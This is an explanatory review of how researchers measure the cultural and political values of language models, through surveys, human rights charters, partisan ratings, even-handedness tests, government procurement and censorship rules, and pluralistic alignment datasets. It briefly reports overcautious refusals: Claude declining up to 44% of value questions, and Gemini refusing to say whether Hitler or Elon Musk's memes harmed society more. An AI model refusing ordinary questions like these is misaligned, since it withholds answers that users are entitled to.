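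The label researchers give a set of questions also matters. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with local survey answers on a scale from collectivist to individualist.

| Country | Local survey score | Models' advice minus local score |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.94 | +1.85 |
| India | 2.08 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.38 | +0.68 |
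| Japan | 4.07 | −0.43 |

The models' advice was more individualist than local opinion in every country in the table except Japan. The paper suggests that the models had learned an old stereotype of Japan as a group-oriented society. This is possible, but Japan's high individualism score comes from answers such as accepting divorce and attaching little importance to religion. Someone can hold those views and still put family or company first, so the models' advice may have been closer to Japanese life than the score implies.

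If the models had given everyone the same advice, the two columns would add up to the same total for every country. The totals are about 3.8 for Nigeria, 2.9 for India, 4.1 for Germany and 3.6 for Japan. The models therefore seem to have adapted their advice to the country, much more for India than for Nigeria, even though the two have similar local scores.

Pourdavood found much less adaptation in Claude. He rewrote the survey questions as requests for advice. For example, the question about homosexuality became a request from a father whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay. Adding a sentence that said which of 12 countries the user was writing from hardly changed the values implied by the advice. The values didn't change at all in three quarters of the cases he could compare with local survey data. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which values its own advice implied, but a human who rated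 40 of the answers nearly always agreed with it.

Asking a model for advice is closer to how people use chatbots than giving it a questionnaire, and its advice can differ from its questionnaire answers. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect substitute for values and may not represent how models naturally behave. Refusals also limit a comparison with a national population to the opinions that a model states. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to answer as if completing a survey, Claude's refusals rose from 15% to 44% of responses, although its answers hardly changed on the questions it still answered.

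Another approach is to study what models say to real users. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* follows an earlier analysis of 700,000 anonymized conversations. This approach avoids the artificial setting of a survey but lacks the common questions needed for a comparison with national samples. Nigerians and Germans ask for help with different problems, and no survey has recorded what advice a representative sample of either population would have given.

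### Human rights charters as the standard

A closer match with a population can also make a model worse. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of Tajikistanis told the World Values Survey that it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. GPT-3.5 also answered "never". Its answer was skewed relative to Tajikistan, but few people would want OpenAI to correct that.

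Zhou and colleagues therefore compared models with human rights charters as well as with populations. They gave the survey to five models and first measured how close each one's answers were to those of WEIRD countries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the most WEIRD by this measure. BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, was the least WEIRD, followed by Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated any article of a charter. The table shows the percentage of answers that did.

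| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

(ASEAN is an association of Southeast Asian countries.)

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures match the percentage-point gaps between these two models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. Qwen was nearly level with GPT-3.5, and BLOOM was 1.7 points worse. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5, though by only 0.1 points under the African one. These results don't support the paper's claim that the trend was consistent across charters. GPT-4 did best under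 every charter, which might reflect more careful post-training as much as WEIRD values.

The differences are also small relative to the likely errors. The survey has roughly 280 questions, so if each counts once, the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM is about ten answers. The judges agreed with human verdicts on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of those answers were violations, a judge that never reported a violation would have agreed on 86%.

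Some of the verdicts are also questionable. BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man, which is clearly demeaning. But the judges also counted as a violation GPT-4's and BLOOM's answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in "this country's elections". The question doesn't name a country, and reporting an abuse is different from approving of it. Even the human annotators disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates anyone's rights or is just a preference.

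The best argument for charters is that they protect people whom a majority would outvote. A national average includes the opinions of men who approve of wife-beating, and matching it gives those opinions weight against the women concerned. Charters also have a better claim to international agreement than one company's principles. In 1948, 48 of the UN's 58 members voted for the Universal Declaration and none voted against it, and the regional charters share its commitment to dignity and equality. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, urge Anthropic to use human rights law to define the ethical terms that its constitution leaves open. The 2023 version of the constitution drew on the Universal Declaration, along with Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article about the much longer version that replaced it in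 January 2026.

Critics can reply that the Universal Declaration has a cultural origin too. Pourdavood describes it as a product mainly of Western liberal humanism, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the UN adopted it. The regional charters partly answer this objection, but they differ in emphasis. The African charter gives more weight to collective rights, while the ASEAN and Arab charters give more weight to state sovereignty and local values. Choosing among these documents is again a choice of reference, and it affects the results. BLOOM had the most violations of the five models under the Universal Declaration but the second fewest under the Arab charter.

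Charters are also a poor fit for many survey questions because they are meant mainly to govern how states treat people. Equal rights in marriage don't settle whether a couple should prefer that the husband earn the money, although Zhou and colleagues' judges treated agreement with that view as a violation. The Universal Declaration protects both the devout and the indifferent, so it doesn't settle how important religion should be in someone's life. A model could respect every article and still answer such questions as either a Swede or a Nigerian might.

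## Political slant as judged by partisans, the public and the state

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the right to life but doesn't mention the death penalty. In 2025, researchers asked models whether the United States should keep the death penalty. One from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. Whether that answer is biased depends on the standard, which could be what Americans believe, how Americans perceive the answer, how the model would respond to the opposite request, or what a government has decreed.

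### What Americans believe

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They used Pew's respondents as the reference, both for the whole country and for 60 groups within it. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the same questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

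Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers, so Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far answers have to move. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, let $P_k$ and $Q_k$ be the shares of people and of the model's probability at or below answer $k$. The score is

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

averaged over all questions. If everyone chose "a great deal", the first of four answers, a model that always chose the second would score 0.67 and one that always chose the last would score 0.

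All 60 groups were closer to the national distribution of answers than any model was. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The table compares an OpenAI base model with a post-trained one.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
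| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift is only relative, because the post-trained model was farther from every group in the table and had moved least from liberals and the well-off. The two models also aren't a strict before-and-after pair, since OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so training on human feedback doesn't always have this effect.

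Much of the fall probably occurred because the model's answers became less varied. The post-trained model typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, and it expressed approval of Joe Biden with about that probability. Suppose a hypothetical group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four ordered answers. A model that picks at random scores 0.83, while one that always gives the group's favorite answer scores 0.67. A base model can therefore look representative because it doesn't clearly favor any answer.

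Every model poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Mormons were also poorly represented. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers were over 65. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models, whose outputs no annotator had rated, also represented these groups poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

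Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades in Gallup's polls, so a model that always argues for abolishing it disagrees with the majority. A model that always argued for keeping it would also be skewed, because it would leave out a large minority. OpinionQA requires the model to choose an option and counts refusals separately, so it can't score an answer that sets out both sides, which is what most companies now say they want. Santurkar and colleagues, who created OpinionQA, advise against treating a close match with the public as a goal.

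### How partisans perceive the answers

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans the anonymized answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people.

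*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's models, whose perceived slant was too small to distinguish from neutral.

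The agreement between the parties is the study's most persuasive result. If only Republicans had seen a slant, the most likely explanation would have been that they dislike answers they disagree with. The agreement was weaker in a later round, which covered major models released by late summer 2025. Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models he compared by party. Grok was the most left-slanted model in that round, although Elon Musk promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI.

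Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also asked the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers acknowledged uncertainty and gave arguments from both sides, and readers found them less slanted, higher in quality and more trustworthy. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. Partisans rated answers that favored their own side higher than their opponents rated them, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest. People's preferences about chatbot answers therefore differ from their political beliefs, and divide the parties much less. However, taking part in a study about slant may have made neutrality seem more important than it would in ordinary use.

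A sample of Americans can only show where the American center is. Every member of the European Union has abolished the death penalty, so a German reader might see nothing left-wing in the answer from Alibaba's model. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about public health insurance, which conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept. A model that Americans found neutral on that subject could seem right-wing in Britain. Averaging in the judgments of British and German readers wouldn't solve the problem, because the average might not match the center of any country.

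### How a model treats opposite requests

Developers have mostly chosen a standard that doesn't require knowing what anyone believes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair approached a topic from opposite sides, for example with one prompt asking the model to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and the other for the Republican alternative. A model counted as even-handed if it gave both sides similar engagement, depth and strength of evidence. Fortune (2025) noted that the results came out as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

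| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, which gave them instructions before the conversation to be politically balanced. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a substantial difference, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may be partly due to the prompt. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%, about the same as their predecessors, but scores that high could not rise much further. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8 was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions.

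Grok did very well on this test in the same year that Americans judged it the most left-slanted model. Both results can be right, because a model may argue either side competently on request and still lean left when someone asks what the country should do. Under Anthropic's standard, anyone who wants to call the death penalty answer biased must also ask the model to defend the death penalty and compare the two replies.

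Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and adds that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of real Americans. Anthropic responds that GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the models are consistent, but both could be wrong if they learned similar ideas of balance. In one important disagreement, described in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed them.

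OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that ran from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
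- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how rarely people ask about politics. If, hypothetically, one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

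A test of equal treatment needs no opinion poll, but someone still has to decide which requests are opposites. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties, and Anthropic concentrated on current American debates. Pairing requests this way works well in a two-party system, but in a country with six parties in parliament, a request to defend one party's housing policy has no single opposite. OpenAI's early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but this doesn't show where the political center lies in any of them.

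### The same model under different tests

Political quizzes can also place models, but their designers choose the zero point. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three such quizzes to 26 models. On the best known, the Political Compass, 96.3% of the results fell in the libertarian-left quarter. But the quiz's vertical axis, which is meant to measure support for authority, had almost no correlation with the authority scale of another quiz (0.05). It correlated much more strongly with that quiz's scale of cultural progressivism (−0.64). Models may therefore score as libertarian mainly because they give culturally progressive answers.

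In June 2026, the Washington Post tested newer models with the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning answers 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

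The Post had limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a rerun that removed the restrictions one at a time:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
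| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. The step therefore again used public opinion to decide which questions count as political disputes. The percentages imply that it removed 11 of the 30 questions, and that GPT-5.5 had given 36 of its 51 one-sided answers to those 11.

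Two newer models then scored the same answers more strictly, checking whether each answer gave one side more weight or expressed a preference for it. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.5 therefore looked clearly left-leaning, though it had looked fairly balanced when answers only had to mention both sides. The stricter standard seems closer to what most people mean by neutral, but it depends on fine judgments, and AI models made nearly all of them here.

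### Rules set by governments

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, so companies can still sell other models to the public. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma that models must not favor. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can meet this last condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results.

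The White House budget office followed with procurement guidance in December 2025. It required agencies to add these principles to new contracts for language models, and to existing ones where practicable, and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply documentation and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance doesn't set a maximum slant or specify which population should judge it. A one-sided answer about the death penalty might therefore be acceptable if the developer hadn't intended it or had disclosed the values behind it.

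The order may have had little effect on the chatbots the public uses. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. The Post's 2026 test also found that most still leaned left. Neither result shows whether vendors are complying, since the version an agency gets may have different instructions and settings. Democrats worry instead that companies will tilt their models to the right to please the government.

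China's rules cover far more products and prescribe what models may generate. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the twelve official core socialist values, which include patriotism, equality and the rule of law. They must also prevent content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms with the authorities.

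Technical requirements issued in 2024 turned these rules into tests with pass marks. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. On a second list, which included questions about China's political system, it could refuse no more than 5%. The 5% limit keeps a provider from avoiding politics altogether. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

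Neither government's standard depends on what its citizens believe. In Haslett and colleagues' study, Chinese models answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, so the core socialist values evidently allow a wide range of answers on subjects such as divorce. A model could also break the Chinese rules by giving an opinion that many Chinese people hold. The American standard is neutrality, which sounds less partisan, but the administration chose the order's only example of dogma, and a different administration would probably have chosen another.

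### Whether a liberal tilt is a fault

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, accept that most models lean left but deny that this is a bias. They asked seven models to rank five moral principles, and all seven put care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Conservatives usually give the last three more weight than liberals do. On twelve scales of political ideology, the models were more liberal than a typical American adult by an average of 13% of each scale's range. This reference is strange because the models themselves had estimated how a typical American would answer.

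Neuman and colleagues argue that this tilt is the expected result of training on democratic, rights-focused discourse. Much of the training text comes from educated Westerners who write about individual rights and preventing harm, and academic ethics relies on universal principles that fit well with care and fairness. Annotators then reward inclusive answers, and companies avoid the kinds of moral judgment most likely to cause offense. They add that having a political position is different from being prejudiced against people who hold another. They compare the models to the people in John Rawls's thought experiment, who choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it.

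The distinction between a position and a prejudice is useful, but explaining how the tilt arose doesn't justify it. If the text comes mostly from educated Westerners, a model trained on it has not combined the views of all humanity. Rawls's choosers are impartial because they don't know their own interests, whereas the people who wrote the web knew theirs. A conservative could also reply that loyalty and authority are moral principles too, and that the two sides disagree about exactly whether those principles should rank last.

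Neuman and colleagues' results suggest that the tilt comes partly from decisions made after the models' initial training on human text. When they asked the models to leave out the effect of fine-tuning, the average lean fell from 13% to 3%. Because a model's account of its own fine-tuning is unreliable, they also compared the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model, and found the post-trained one 11% more liberal. Much of that difference comes from one scale, about sexism, on which the base model strongly agreed with every statement. The average difference over the other eleven scales is about 3%. OpinionQA therefore provides better evidence for an effect of fine-tuning than this study does.

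### Questions of fact

Public opinion is the wrong standard for questions with a known answer, because a model that matched it would repeat the public's false beliefs. Neutrality can fail on such questions too. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and that Google quickly corrected the response.

Accuracy may produce some of the measured tilt. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained only to prefer truthful statements still leaned modestly left. The post also argues that evidence on climate change, vaccines and tariffs pushes models toward positions that count as left-wing in the United States. This argument is convincing for vaccine safety but less so for tariffs. Economists can show that a tariff raises prices, but a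 voter may still think the jobs or security it protects are worth the cost.

Many political questions combine fact and value. The death penalty debate, for example, includes the empirical question of whether executions deter murder, on which the evidence is disputed, and the moral question of whether a murderer deserves to die. A model can report the state of the evidence on the first and describe the competing views on the second. Hall wants developers to document when a model does each, though he concedes that deciding which facts are settled is enormously difficult.

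A test of equal treatment can penalize a model for getting the facts right. Some of Anthropic's prompts ask what research supports a position, and the grading checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides. Where the research heavily favors one side, accurate replies for the two sides will differ in strength. Hall suspects that readers may see bias in a model that simply states the facts, which would give measures of perceived slant a similar weakness. He and his colleagues plan to test this with questions that have clear answers.

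## Pluralistic alignment proposals and the populations they name

Pluralistic alignment tries to make models reflect human disagreement instead of one averaged preference, so someone repeatedly has to decide which views to include. For example, a model can describe both sides of the death penalty debate without adopting either, but someone has decided which views count as the two sides.

### Three answers to one question

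*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a pluralistic model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with an invented example about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In it, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

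| Aim | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Describes all three positions in one answer |
| Steerable pluralism | When told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, answers from that point of view |
| Distributional pluralism | Over many conversations, gives the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers |

(The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)

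Overton pluralism fits advice, and steerable pluralism fits products that users can customize. Distributional pluralism is useful mainly for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey. It makes less sense for a chatbot, because someone who asks once about car-free streets would have a one-in-five chance of hearing only that nothing should change.

None of the three definitions specifies whose views count. For Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer as one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one that "significant swaths of the population" would agree with. That population could be just the city's residents, or it could include commuters who drive in. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which perspectives users may request and whether an answer represents them faithfully. People with limited mobility may disagree about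 car-free streets, because some depend on cars and others find traffic dangerous. Distributional pluralism can't be applied without choosing a population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target should be for a general model like ChatGPT but leave the question open.

The choice of population affects the score even when the model's answer stays the same. Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for Overton pluralism. Coverage is the share of people's positions that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the model's positions that people actually hold. Suppose a model mentions the broad expansion and the expansion with exemptions, but not the option of no change. If residents hold all three positions, its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1. If commuters hold only the exemptions and no-change positions, both figures are 1/2. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language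 Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give answers that include several positions, but even with a better training method, a developer still has to choose which set of positions to use.

### Which populations researchers have tested

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 14, 2026, and sorted them by aim and by the people whose judgments define success. Twenty-nine papers specified both clearly enough to be included in their table, which has 38 entries because some papers belong in several cells.

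| Aim | Aggregate population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The cell for steerable pluralism is empty partly by definition, because the perspective a model is told to take is usually narrower than a whole population's. The two empty Overton cells are more interesting. No eligible paper tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or age group consider reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which positions each group finds defensible.

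They caution that the counts describe only their own collection, not the whole field. Some of the 41 works outside the table deal with invented personas or neighboring topics, so a work's absence doesn't always mean the researchers forgot to name a population. A paper in the "aggregate" column may have studied a national sample rather than humanity at large, since such samples count as aggregate unless the researchers compare countries or condition the model on one.

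### When errors cancel out

If everyone belongs to exactly one group, a population's opinion is a weighted mixture of its groups' opinions:

$$P(y) = \sum_g w_g\, P_g(y)$$

Here $P_g(y)$ is the share of group $g$ that gives answer $y$, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. A model can match the mixture and still get every group wrong. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size favor an option at 80% and 20%, and the model reverses them. The groups could be non-drivers and drivers:

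| Group | People in favor | Model in favor | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-drivers | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Drivers | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For each group, the distance is $\frac{1}{2}(|0.8-0.2| + |0.2-0.8|) = 0.6$. For everyone together, it is 0, because the people and the model both average 50% ($0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2$).

The cancellation is complete only because the groups are the same size. If non-drivers made up three quarters of the city, 65% of people and 35% of the model's answers would be in favor, and the overall distance would be 0.3. A total reversal also requires a model that can identify or guess the user's group. With equal groups, a chatbot that has no information about the user could answer 50–50 to everyone and still have an overall distance of 0, but it would be 0.3 away from each group. Wu and Bodhwani offer the example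 as a mathematical possibility and don't claim that any model behaves this way.

Reporting each group separately would reveal the problem, but the researcher then has to choose the groups. Giving every group equal weight doesn't avoid that choice, because splitting one group in two would increase its influence even if nobody's views changed.

### Five ways to choose the people

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is a dataset of people's conversations with models and their opinions of the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), members of the public wrote a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgments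 with the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposed a permanent process for governing a national model, with Denmark as the example.

| Project | Participants | Recruitment | What participants decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people across 75 countries | English-speaking crowdworkers, including census-matched samples from the US and Britain | Which answers they preferred and how an AI should behave |
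| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | A data-labeling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour | Which of four answers they preferred |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | A survey company; sample matched on age, gender, income and region | Which principles to propose and support |
| OpenAI's exercise | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | People who could read English; about a third lived in the US | How to rank four answers, and why |
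| Living constitutions | 1,000 simulated citizens | None | Nothing yet; simulated citizens propose and contest provisions |

The recruitment rules exclude some people whom the headline numbers seem to include. PRISM covers 75 countries, but only 1% of its comparisons are in a language other than English, and it has little coverage of the Global South. Collective Constitutional AI screened out Americans who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with anyone. A pilot without this filter had produced poor data, but the technology will affect the excluded people too. The survey company also couldn't match the sample on race.

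### People can choose only what they see

Community Alignment mainly shows that a good sample of people isn't enough. Before presenting the dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey a separate group of about 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four possible answers each. For most requests, two answers expressed opposite values, such as religious and secular ones, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

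People's choices varied widely within every country. Answers in English from 21 models clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner, where The Economist also found most frontier models. Only 41% of people had scores within the models' range or further into that corner.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each person answered about 14 questions on these two dimensions, or seven for each if the questions were evenly divided, and chance alone would spread out scores based on so few choices. The models' scores were steadier because each averaged a model's answers to the full set of prompts. The main analysis also left out every case where someone preferred Llama's default answer, which may have removed some of the evidence that people like what models already say. Still, neither problem explains why the models' answers were so alike.

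That similarity limits what annotators can teach a model. A grieving user may want an answer that draws on their faith, but if the model offers four secular answers, the user's choice among them can't show this. With ordinary sampling, only 15% of sets of four answers contained at least one with traditional values, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

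Zhang, Milli and colleagues then trained two Llama models on PRISM's prompts, using several standard methods. Training on the original answers, which came from 21 different models, barely moved Llama toward any of the four values tested. After training on the deliberately varied answers, the models beat the starting models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons on the chosen value. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, but GPT-4o did both the labeling and the judging. The training did not use the preferences of PRISM's participants or Community Alignment's annotators.

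### What PRISM's participants asked for

PRISM also asked its participants to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought companies suppressed.

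Other requests conflicted. About 15% of participants mentioned how human an AI should seem. Of those, 57% wanted it to be humanlike and 33% didn't, while the rest had mixed feelings. Among the 11% who mentioned guardrails such as refusals, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would tend to reflect the larger group's preference. Many participants also made their requests conditional, for example by accepting rude language only when a user asks for it, and a choice between two answers can't record those conditions.

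The low percentages don't show that people disagree about most values. The replies averaged 40 words, so someone who asked for truth and brevity may not have had room to mention politeness. Two human coders also agreed only moderately about which values a reply contained (kappa = 0.49). The splits over humanlike behavior and guardrails are better evidence of disagreement because people took opposite sides.

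People don't always choose what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but people who ask a question often can't tell which answer is wrong.

The choice of annotators could also shift the balance between values. In an exploratory analysis, people with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. If these differences hold up, a company that hires mostly specialists would collect a different idea of a good answer as well as better-informed judgments.

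### Letting the public write the rules

Collective Constitutional AI gave participants more control than a dataset does. They proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes in all. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, 275 statements remained. Software then sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

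$$GAC(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score, called group-aware consensus, had to reach about 0.723 for a statement to enter the constitution. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff there to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the formula protects a minority that is large and distinctive enough to form its own group. Suppose the larger group contained two thirds of the participants, and 95% of that group and 60% of the smaller one supported a rule. Then 83% of all participants would agree, but the score would be 0.57 and the rule would fail. The formula wouldn't protect 50 members of a religious minority who usually voted with a larger group of 670. If all 50 rejected a rule that everyone else in their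 group accepted, agreement there would still be 93%, and the rule would pass easily as long as the other group liked it too.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution did about as well on language and mathematics as the model with Anthropic's, and it showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. On OpinionQA, however, it matched the opinions of every American political group less closely, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants, a representative sample of Americans, had favored rules about being objective and impartial. The model was arguably skewed relative to their opinions because it followed their preferences about how a chatbot should behave.

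OpenAI's participants had less power, because they ranked answers to prompts that the company had chosen. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The reasoning model had also been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training and not from the Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

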